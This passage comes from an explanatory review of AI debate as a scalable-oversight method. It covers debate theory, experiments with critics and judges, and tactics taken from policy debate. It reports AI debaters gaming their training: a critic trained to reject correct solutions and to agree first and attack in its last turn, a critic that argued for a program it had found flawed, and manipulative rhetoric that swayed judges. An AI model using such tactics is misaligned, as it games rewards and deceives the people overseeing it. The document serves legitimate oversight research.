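The protocol also stops a dishonest Bob from winning just by expressing doubt. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a claim is true, with a depth of 3 and a stability of 4. If Bob gives the claim a probability of 100% and stays honest, she receives $1/4^4 = 1/256$ at the start and nothing afterwards. If he says 50% instead, her initial reward falls to $1/512$ on average, and she declares his figure too low. If he then gives honest probabilities for the parts, the draw comes out "true" and she gains half of that round's stake of $1/64$.

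Bob can delay this by also lying about the parts. But with a stability of 4, if he is off by 50 percentage points about the claim, he must be off by at least 12.5 points about some part. Alice pursues that part, and the stake is now four times as large.

| When Bob's lie is exposed | Smallest possible error by then (percentage points) | Stake | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 50 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
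| Second split | 12.5 | 1/16 | 1/128 |
| Third split | 3.125 | 1/4 | 1/128 |
| Human judgement | 0.78 | 1 | 1/128 |

Whenever the truth comes out, Bob loses at least four times what he saved by lying at the start, so his best strategy against an honest Alice is to be honest. This leaves her with $1/256$.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results, which they call completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can secure a minimum reward. Suppose that for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, Alice knows the correct answer to every part that could come up, and that for all but a fraction $\gamma$, her argument has stability $\rho$. Then she has a strategy that, on at least $1-2\gamma$ of questions, gives her an average total reward $V$ of

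$$\mathbb{E}[V]\ge\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

against any Bob, however powerful.

Soundness means that a dishonest prover can't do as well. For every strategy that Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward across questions to

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more work. With stability 4 and depth 3, an Alice who always answers correctly can secure about $1/256$, while one who is right half the time gets at most $1/512+\eta$.

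These are averages over many debates. The last round's stake is 256 times the honest prover's guaranteed reward, so one debate's payoff is very weak evidence about one claim. The protocol is therefore designed for training and wouldn't give the approver in the database case a verdict on a single deletion. Even in training, a designer would need on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal, which is 64 in this example, or about 1,000 if Bob had to pick parts at random from ten at each split.

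The guarantee on Bob's effort is less reassuring, because the proof limits his effort to a small multiple of Alice's only if she splits each claim into very few parts. With $q$ parts, the bound includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about 33,000 for five parts and about a billion for ten. This is an upper limit, and a real model might need much less effort. The proof also builds Bob's strategy by a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training still has to find one.

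Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, Alice will answer more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of questions correctly. For this result to guarantee 95% accuracy in the example, her knowledge and her argument's stability could each fail on no more than about one question in 25,600, which is a very demanding condition for arguments in ordinary language.

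### Stability, and the true arguments that lose

Formally, let $z$ be the true answers to the parts of a claim, and let $M(z)$ be the verdict that follows from them. Suppose Bob's probabilities produce answers $z'$ that get each part wrong at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. The argument has stability $\rho$ if, for every $\epsilon$ and every such set of probabilities,

$$P\big(M(z')\neq M(z)\big)\le\rho\,\epsilon.$$

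A lower number means a more stable argument. The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability using the probability of each part given the others, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the 2026 version, found and corrected the error. The new definition limits only how often each part is wrong overall, so the errors can be coordinated in the most damaging way.

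Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the claim that most trials of a drug found it effective. If eight of twelve trials were favourable, Bob has to misreport two of the eight to remove the majority. If he chooses the two at random, each favourable trial has a $2/8$ chance of being misreported, and the verdict is wrong every time. The verdict is then wrong four times as often as any one favourable trial. Bob can't achieve a higher ratio, so the stability is 4. If he misreports each favourable trial only 5% of the time, he can make the verdict wrong at most 20% of the time.

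An argument with twenty parts that must all be true is much more fragile. Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He is then wrong about the whole claim, but his probability for each part is off by only 5 percentage points. If he repeats this through three splits, he is off by only 1 in 8,000 when a person judges. In a debate designed for stability 4, an honest Alice would then get a total of $1/8{,}000$ instead of the $1/256$ she could otherwise rely on. The designer could set the stability to 20, but her guaranteed reward would then be only $1/160{,}000$, and the training signal would be no better than from random checks.

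An honest Bob would say the same about an obfuscated argument with one hidden mistake. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it gives Alice almost no reward in either. The soundness result doesn't assume stability, so a false argument fails whether or not it is stable. But a true argument also fails if it isn't stable, so stability matters for usefulness and not for safety. In policy debate terms, the presumption is against the prover, who loses if neither side can find an error.

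Some true arguments lose, including long proofs in which every step is essential. The agent in the database case would have the same problem if it tried to show that no service uses the storage by ruling out hundreds of services one at a time. But Alice needs only one stable argument, and the agent might find one by combining several records that each cover every service, such as access logs and billing data. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write proofs a computer can check and use debate only for the less exact claims.

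Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) run into a similar difficulty in *How to Avoid Debate*, where they design protocols with a single prover and no opponent, so the whole burden is on the proposer. One group of protocols works only if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, which lets the judge check just a sample. They also cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that relies on outside judgements, since some results depend on every one of those judgements being right. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2024 protocol in which Alice writes out every step, can check even these fragile arguments, because Bob only has to point to one wrong step. Whether an opponent can also help when a fragile argument is too long to write out is still an open question.

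### Objections and replies

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first version in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, where several researchers objected. Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title, although its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

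Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether she had already known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, or whether she thought the soundness result too weak to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to accept the honest arguments that look the same.

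She seems right, and Irving agreed with her overall assessment. The protocol still improves on a judge who ignores long arguments, because it accepts the stable ones. Its value depends on how often honest debaters can find a stable argument. Barnes thought that the debaters in her own experiments might have found one more often if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving said that later experiments on debate had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and that he hoped to see more with human participants.

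Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim with no stable argument. Barnes answered that the 2025 definition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each split, so it no longer excludes such a proof outright. But the proof's stability number is as large as its number of parts, and Alice's reward shrinks accordingly.

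A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes Alice and Bob have the same knowledge and abilities, as two copies of one model would. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given, Irving thought she shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from him. He accepted that a stronger or very different Alice could win with arguments Bob can't answer.

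Charlie Steiner asked what happens if judges are biased. Suppose people always rate gloomy-sounding claims as improbable. Alice writes the claims, so she can word them to exploit this bias. Bob must then either disagree with the human judge at the end or contradict his own earlier probabilities, and he loses either way. Irving called this a big issue and didn't claim that the protocol solves it. Debate is only a faster substitute for examining every part of an argument, and even that examination could reach the wrong answer if human judgements are consistently wrong.

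### Training a prover and an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise experimenters to give debaters unequal roles, with Alice proposing and defending a solution while Bob looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. They also recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Alice then learns from debates against a Bob who has already adapted to her current strategy, which is the situation the theorem describes.

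Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested the 2025 protocol by training two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to debate questions about long passages. They updated the estimator five times as often as the prover. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, and they didn't become more truthful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and argue that the model's small size doesn't fully explain the failure.

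That may be true, but one small model is weak evidence for it. Before any training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it directly on the correct answers to individual parts, whereas in the protocol Bob learns only from the rewards he wins and loses against Alice. Their result shows the equilibrium is not easy to reach, but a fair test of the protocol would need a model that can at least follow its rules.

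## Whether a proposer and a critic make the judge more accurate

Researchers can also test debate without training models to win. They have existing models argue, show the exchange to a weaker judge, and compare its verdicts with an answer key. By 2024, such experiments had found that debate improved accuracy mostly when the judge couldn't see the source material, as in the short-story debates of 2023. It helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything. Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge who can see both the problem and the proposed answer.

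### Five pairings of debaters and judges

The proposer writes an answer, and the critic decides whether to agree with it and explains why. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and the judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests as the answer key, and 120 abstract visual puzzles. The study compared this format with open consultancy, which has no critic.

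The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for approvals is the harmonic mean of the share of approved answers that were correct and the share of correct answers that the judge approved. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for rejections, so a judge who approves everything scores badly even if most answers are correct.

The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in percentage points. It also gives both kinds of mistake as a share of all answers, first under consultancy and then under debate.

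| Debaters / judge | Task | Macro-F1 | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
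| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

Debate clearly reduced false approvals in three pairings, by 7.3 to 10.0 points. The changes for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen models were too small to distinguish from zero, but the experiment could have missed a real gain of 3 to 5 points.

About 26% of the larger Qwen proposer's programs were wrong. The judge approved roughly 61% of these after a consultancy and 33% after a debate, and about 95% of the correct programs either way. Its approval had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 after a consultancy and 2.9 after a debate. The approver in the database example needed a ratio of 2.25, so at these error rates only a debate would have been enough. Real deletion requests could have quite different error rates.

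The gain doesn't seem to come just from giving the judge more to read. On the same programming problems, adding a second consultant with its own answer raised macro-F1 by only 2.1 points, which could be chance. On puzzles, reading the proposer's defence of its answer made the Opus judge more likely to approve both correct and wrong answers. When the judge saw answers with no argument, 21.0% of its verdicts were false rejections and 16.0% were false approvals. After it had read the defence, the figures were 2.5% and 27.7%.

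### Objections to the measure

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also described the results in a forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* In the comments, Julian Michael worried that macro-F1 could favour debate. Suppose half of all answers are correct and two judges guess at random. The judge that approves half of the answers gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while the one that approves 90% gets about 0.40. Because judges approve more often under consultancy, consultancy might score worse for this reason alone.

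The researchers replied by calculating the scores that guessing would produce. With the larger Qwen models, the judge approved 79.0% of answers after debates and 86.4% after consultancies. Guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, about one point apart, while the measured difference was 14 points. They also tried Youden's J, the share of correct answers approved minus the share of wrong answers approved, which averages zero for any guesser. Debate still scored higher wherever it had helped under macro-F1. Plain accuracy also rose, by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen models. Michael was right that macro-F1 can mislead, but that doesn't explain these gains.

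The answer key can also be unreliable. In an earlier experiment by the same group, on a different set of programming tasks, the judge approved 90% of the answers marked wrong when it saw a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. The group blamed faulty tests and ambiguous specifications. This explanation is plausible, because a review of all 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 646.

### What the critic and the judge each have to do

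Elasky and colleagues think that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims against the problem. A judge who instead treats those claims as testimony just summarises them and decides whom to believe.

The evidence for the critic's advantage is fairly good. All the debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the pairings that gained nothing. But in those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge working from the answer alone. When the researchers replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a model as strong as the debaters and kept every speech the same, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better after consultancies but hardly any better after debates.

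The evidence about checking is weaker. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of cases after consultancies and 31% after debates. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 67% and 53%. The judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 88% of cases in both formats. Claude Opus labeled whether the judges had checked, and nobody had yet compared its labels with human ones. The two conditions also held or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show the effect of either one alone.

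In the revised forum post, the researchers suspect that much of the judges' success came from simply agreeing with the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. This gap isn't conclusive, because problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too. But if the researchers are right, the judges did well mostly because the critic was a better classifier, and the debate itself contributed little.

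The June 2026 revision also added mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy on these problems for the gpt-oss models, which had gained nothing on code. However, their judge's macro-F1 was 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 after a consultancy and 0.746 after a debate, so the critic only made up for the harm done by the proposer's one-sided defence.

### A chance to reply

Elasky and colleagues also removed the later speeches, so the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening assessment. In the three pairings that had gained from debate, the judge reached the same verdict as in a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, with no measurable difference in macro-F1.

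Later speeches changed 104 of the smallest Qwen judge's verdicts from rejection to approval and only 28 from approval to rejection. Accuracy hardly changed, because the judge approved more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. Letting the proposer reply seems mainly to have made this weak judge more likely to approve.

This evidence is about giving debaters a chance to reply, not requiring them to. The judge's instructions didn't say that an unanswered argument counts as granted, as it usually does in policy debate, and the puzzle judges had to ignore concessions altogether. The debaters also spoke simultaneously in each round, so they could respond only to speeches from earlier rounds.

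Replies might help the judge more in the database case, because the agent could reply with a record that the critic hasn't seen. In the experiment, the proposer and critic saw the same problem.

### A critic that may agree

When a critic is free to agree with the proposer, its agreement gives the judge information. The published error rates show how much, and we can use them in place of the invented figures given earlier for a critic's silence.

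| Critic | Wrong answers it agreed with | Correct answers it opposed | Likelihood ratio when it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 1% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 27% | 5% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37% | 16% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 3% | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 4% | 1.8 |

If an approver is initially 80% confident, agreement from the Gemini critic raises that confidence to about 95%. Agreement from the Opus critic raises it only to 88%, below the 90% threshold. Each critic was the same model as its proposer, and the Opus critic agreed with about half of the wrong answers. A commenter on the forum suggested testing critics from other model families, which might miss different errors.

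If a critic must oppose every answer, right or wrong, the judge can learn only from its reasons, not from the fact that it objects. Elasky and colleagues didn't test such a critic, so their results don't show whether a duty to oppose would have helped. Michael called their format "a scaffolded grader" and thought research on oversight should test adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models in both kinds. Michael's point matters most if the models may be untrustworthy, since a critic that is free to agree could choose not to challenge a bad answer.

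The critic could choose its side but couldn't change it later. In one debate, the proposer had written a program to build a tree from $n$ points so that the sizes of its branches add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the program rejected only totals below $n$. The critic had already declared the program correct. While preparing its speech, it worked out that two points always give a total of 3, so the program might wrongly accept a total of 2. It then referred to an instruction to defend its position and still argued that the program was correct. The judge found the flaw anyway by trying three points and a total of 3.

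Elasky and colleagues say the critic supplied the decisive check in this debate, but the transcript they print doesn't support that. Their main example of a failed debate has a similar problem. They say the judge imagined a special case in the code for an input of zero, but the printed code contains one. Their statistics don't depend on these examples, but the examples add little support for their explanation of why debate works.

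### Experts who may change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debaters with fixed positions and experts who could concede. They gave expert-level multiple-choice questions to two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They kept 620 cases in which the two models in a pair disagreed and one was right. The judges were two much weaker models.

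In the debates, each expert had to defend its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the experts looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer after each exchange. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns.

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
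| Separate arguments from both experts | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of twelve combinations of experts, judge and question set. The debate result was no better than choosing between the two answers at random, and worse than when the experts argued without responding to each other. Here, requiring the experts to hold their positions and keep opposing each other seems to have made the judge less accurate.

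However, disagreement resolution left the judge little to decide. The experts nearly always reached agreement, and in the reported breakdown, the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the better expert in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than disagreement resolution achieved. On the hardest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 63.6% of the time, but after it discussed them with GPT-4o, the judges were right only about 38% of the time. GPT-4o often gave up correct answers as well as wrong ones.

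Jiang and colleagues also tested stronger judges with the GPT-4o and Claude pair, and debate was then about 3 to 4 points ahead. They assume that the experts are broadly honest, but in the database case the agent is trying to get its request approved. If it persuaded a cooperative critic to agree, the approver would see a consensus instead of an objection.

### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured judges' beliefs before and after a debate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for two opposing statements about little-known scientific or technological developments, in three short turns per side. The 507 human participants were split among five conditions, including ordinary debate, consultancy and group discussion.

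Among people who judged the same question before and after reading an ordinary debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started well below 50%, so even random answers would have raised its accuracy towards that level. The final difference of about nine points between debate and consultancy could also be chance, since each condition had only about a hundred people. Another group, who read debates and then discussed them, provides some support. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, although this change wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

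The results for AI judges were mixed. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. Most of the larger models already knew the answers to many of the questions, so they had less to gain than the human judges. The comparison doesn't show that people are better at judging debates in general.

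A judge's existing belief works somewhat like a presumption, since the debate has to overcome it. The researchers therefore gave some AI judges a false general belief about the topic. After debates, accuracy among these judges rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. It is hard to know how much the arguments caused these changes, because the researchers told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if given strong reasons.

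When human judges reported at least 85% confidence after a debate, they were right 75% of the time. Only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. An approver who needs a 90% probability of being right therefore shouldn't rely on judges' stated confidence alone.

### Changing only the default verdict

None of these studies changes only the judge's default verdict or only which side has the burden of proof. The closest is by Elasky and colleagues, who ran the programming judges a second time with simpler instructions. The original instructions told judges to approve when in doubt, to reject a program only if they could show an input on which it failed, to distrust the proposer's defence, and to trace an example themselves. The second run removed all four instructions at once.

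With the simpler instructions, the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 after consultancies but only from 0.83 to 0.85 after debates. This halved debate's advantage over consultancy to 7.3 points, which is probably the better estimate. The gpt-oss judge got worse, partly because more of its verdicts were badly formatted. In the original forum post, Elasky and colleagues say the longer instructions had caused far more false rejections without a matching fall in false approvals. This is surprising, because those instructions told judges to approve when in doubt. Perhaps their demands for scepticism outweighed that default, but the experiment can't show what each instruction did.

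The puzzle judges had nearly the opposite default. They could approve an answer only after working out the rule themselves, but one confirmed mismatch was enough to reject it. Comparing them with the programming judges wouldn't show the effect of the default alone, because the tasks and most of the models differ too.

The other comparisons have similar problems. Moving from consultancy to debate adds both a critic's knowledge and an opponent the proposer must answer. Disagreement resolution changes whether the experts may concede, but also their aim and when they stop. The study of human and AI judges has no proposer, so neither statement wins by default.

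A direct test would take little work because the same judge could read the same saved debates several times, as in the second run by Elasky and colleagues. One instruction would be to approve when undecided, another to reject when undecided, and a third to give only a probability. Suppose the judge is undecided about 100 answers, of which 74 are correct. Approving them all produces 26 false approvals, and rejecting them all produces 74 false rejections. Either default might be preferable, depending on how harmful each kind of mistake is, but neither makes the judge better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A default could do that only if it changed how carefully the judge checks the answers, and comparing the three sets of responses would show whether it did.

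Testing the debaters' burden of proof would require new debates, because the burden might change how they argue. If both debaters know that the proposer loses when the judge is undecided, the proposer might present more evidence from the start, and the critic might try only to raise doubts.

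## How debaters exploit unequal obligations

If the critic wins whenever the judge remains in doubt, it has a reason to create doubt about sound proposals as well as unsound ones. Policy debaters have had similar incentives for decades and have found many ways to win that have little to do with whether the plan is good.

### Making more arguments than anyone can answer

Policy judges treat an unanswered argument as granted, so a team gains by making more arguments than its opponents have time to answer. Debaters do this by speed-reading, which they call spreading. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, written by someone who debated competitively for three years in high school, puts the pace at about 300 words a minute. At that pace, a nine-minute constructive speech holds about 2,700 words.

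Spreading works because an objection usually takes less time to make than to answer. In the debate about the sign-off plan, the negative can say in three seconds that reviewers will approve everything without reading it, but the affirmative needs much longer to give evidence of what reviewers do. A negative speaker who makes twenty such objections doesn't need all of them to be good, because if the affirmative answers only nineteen, the negative can spend its last speech on the twentieth.

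NCFCA, an American Christian debate league, tells judges not to expect an answer to every argument. It says that ignoring a minor point outweighed by a more important one "should not necessarily be considered a losing move." This advice makes weak arguments less useful, but it requires the judge to decide which arguments are minor. The burden of rejoinder was partly meant to keep that kind of opinion out of the verdict.

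An AI debate would probably limit speeches by the amount of text rather than by time. The forum author wonders whether models would respond by inventing a compressed language to fit more arguments within the limit. This would be worse than human spreading, because the judge in an AI debate is usually the participant least able to keep up.

### Late arguments and the negative block

Policy debate bans new arguments in rebuttals and gives the affirmative the last speech, so that neither team can save its best argument until nobody can reply. To give the affirmative the last speech, the format reverses the speaking order halfway through. This puts the second negative constructive and the first negative rebuttal back to back, separated only by a cross-examination, and debaters call the pair the negative block. In college debate the block lasts fifteen minutes, and the affirmative has six minutes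 to answer it. In high school the block lasts thirteen minutes and the answer five.

The block weakens both safeguards. Its first speech is a constructive, so the negative can save new arguments for it without breaking any rule. The affirmative can't answer them until its first rebuttal, which lasts six minutes. If it runs out of time and skips a point, it can't answer that point in its final speech, because the answer would be new, and so it loses the last word on that point.

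The judge also has to tell a new argument from the development of an old one. Suppose the first negative speaker says that reviews would delay urgent repairs, and the last negative speaker adds that a hospital's records were unavailable for an hour while staff waited for approval. The negative will say the hospital is an example of its original argument, and the affirmative will say it is a new argument because no one had mentioned the hospital before.

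### When the rules become the topic

A team that is losing the argument about the plan can try to win an argument about the rules instead. It might say that the plan falls outside the resolution or that the other team has debated unfairly. Elasky says in a comment on the forum post that the most competitive American formats now have almost no fixed rules beyond two sides, the speech times and a resolution, and that debaters often don't even debate the resolution.

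The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Book 2020* (2020) says college debate in the 2010s sometimes felt like two parallel activities. Traditional teams argued about government policy, while others challenged the policy framework itself or treated the round as a form of political engagement. Teams from the second group won the championship in 2013 and 2017. In the tournament's *2023 Final Round Ballots* (2023), one judge wrote mostly about procedural fairness and how a ballot relates to scholarship.

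It would be unfair to call all of this gaming, because some of these teams think the activity excludes people, and in a round other debaters have to answer them. But if debaters can win by arguing about their obligations, a designer can't rely on those obligations to keep the argument on the proposal. Similarly, an AI critic that can't show an answer is wrong could argue about what counts as a complete answer.

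### How often each side wins

*Sex-Based Disparities in Debate* reviews a 1978 study in which Rosen, Dean and Willis examined every ballot from three high-school tournaments. They found no reliable difference between the number of affirmative and negative wins, but judges more often ranked affirmative speakers first or second of the four debaters. Three tournaments could easily miss a small advantage. If one side truly won 53% of rounds, a study would need about 1,100 rounds for that result to be two standard errors from 50%.

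*Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate* (Henson and Dorasil, 2014) found a side bias at the Tournament of Champions, a high-school championship, between 2004 and 2009. The paper adjusted for differences in ability by using chains of results, on the assumption that if one team beats a second and the second beats a third, the first should beat the third. The side a team debated helped to explain the results even after this adjustment.

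The side that strong teams choose is another clue. The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Alumni News for 2024* (2024) reports that Michigan won the coin toss in the 2024 college final and chose the negative. It beat Kansas, which the University of Kansas' *Facts and Statistics* lists as that year's runner-up. The negative also won the first final, in 1947, by three votes to two. These are only two rounds, and Michigan may have chosen the negative because of what it had prepared against Kansas.

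None of this suggests that either side has a large advantage in policy debate. That is good for debaters, but it is little help in judging whether the format would suit an AI debate. A tournament has to give each side a fair chance, whatever the merits of the resolution. But if an approver receives a hundred requests and eighty are sound, a critic that wins fifty of the debates would serve the approver badly, because at least thirty of those wins would be against sound requests.

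### Training a critic that always gains from rejection

In 2026 Lennie Wells and fellow participants in the MATS research training programme found that AI debaters could learn similar tactics from reward alone. They called their version of the proposer-critic form propose-critique-decide. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and they debated problems from the harder levels of a well-known set of competition mathematics questions. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a small, weaker model from Meta, or, in separate runs, the same Qwen model as the debaters.

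Wells and colleagues compared four ways of training the proposer:

| Training condition | Where the proposer's reward came from |
|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the solution was actually correct |
| Consultancy | The judge's verdict, with no critic |
| Two-turn debate | The judge's verdict after a proposal and a critique |
| Four-turn debate | The judge's verdict after a proposal, a critique, a rebuttal and a final response from the critic |

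The researchers expected the answer key to work best and consultancy worst. With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in all four conditions, and the conditions finished in the expected order, with both debate formats between consultancy and the answer key. With the Qwen judge, the results were too close to rank the conditions. That judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start, so a critic had little to add.

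Meanwhile, in the four-turn debates, the Llama judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and smaller.

Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It would say, for instance, that a solution failed to meet the standard of a complete proof. Like policy debaters' arguments about rules, this is an argument about the standard, and it doesn't require the critic to find a mistake. In the four-turn format, the critic also learned a tactic that Wells and colleagues call a back-stab. It began by saying that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then used its final turn to declare the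 solution wrong.

| Behaviour | Feature of the protocol that explains it | What limits it in policy debate |
|---|---|---|
| The critic attacked correct solutions | It gained from every rejection and lost nothing extra for a false objection | Both teams have to support their claims |
| The critic agreed first and attacked last | It had the final turn, and nobody could reply | Rebuttals can't contain new arguments, and the affirmative speaks last |
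| The judge kept falling for it | Training changed the debaters but not the judge | A judge who has seen a tactic before can discount it |

Wells and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the critic's reward and its last turn. This is a plausible reading of the transcripts, but they didn't test removing one feature while keeping the other. Letting the critic agree wasn't enough to prevent the problem. In experiments without training, critics that were free to agree gave judges useful information, but here the critic got no reward for agreeing unless it set up a later attack.

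The proposer probably kept improving, even though the judge rejected so much good work, because of how Wells and colleagues calculated the training signal. They ran eight debates on each problem and compared the proposer's reward in each one with its average across the eight. The proposer therefore learned from which attempts did better than the others, even when most attempts lost. If, to use invented numbers, the judge accepted 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions would still do better on average, so the proposer would still learn to be correct.

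The same judge would be nearly useless to the approver in the database case. If the approver is 80% confident that a request is sound, a rejection from this judge should lower that only to about 77%. Refusing every request the judge rejected would block four out of five sound requests. A debate can therefore be a decent training method even if it is a bad way to check a single action. But training would also stop working if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, because every attempt would get the same verdict and there would be no differences to learn from.

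Wells and colleagues ran a small experiment and report only one random seed, so a second run could give different results. They also put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. They mention early results from another team in which an untrained critic may have done better than a trained one. If that holds up, much of the benefit would come from having a critic at all, and adversarial training would add little besides the bad habits.

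### Manipulation and human judges

The way a debater argues can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge one debate each about a detective story with a known culprit. Two language models accused different suspects over six turns. In most of the debates, one side argued manipulatively by exploiting the influence of information the judge had seen early on, committing logical fallacies, using needless jargon, or arguing at greater length. The manipulative side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

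On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the style, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone, so the study gives no good reason to think one works better than another.

Liu and colleagues selected their manipulated debates for persuasiveness. They first showed each one to six language models, kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the manipulative side and none changed in the other direction, and rewrote those that failed. The 8.6-point effect is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary rhetoric does. It may be a better guide to what a trained debater could do, since training also selects for whatever persuades the judge. A trained debater would practise on the real judge instead of six substitutes, which could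 make the effect larger.

Another choice probably made manipulation look more powerful than it would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never got to point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, even though that is an opponent's job. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, which may account for some of their effect.

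Even a modest shift can matter when the approval threshold is high. In the earlier database example, the agent convinced the judge in 90% of debates about sound proposals and 40% of debates about unsound ones. This gave a likelihood ratio of 2.25, the minimum the approver needed. If manipulation added 8.6 percentage points to both figures, the ratio would fall to about 2.03, and the approver should refuse even when the agent convinces the judge.

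One possible response is to warn judges about manipulation. In Liu and colleagues' study, the 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others. But the researchers asked about manipulation after the verdict, and people may be quicker to find it in a side they have already rejected.

Judges in the study were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). This may reflect an advantage for the first speaker, or the stories may have differed in difficulty. That side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the two where it spoke first may have been easier. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that two older AI judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, instead favoured the side that spoke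 last. A designer would have to measure the effect of speaking order for each new judge.

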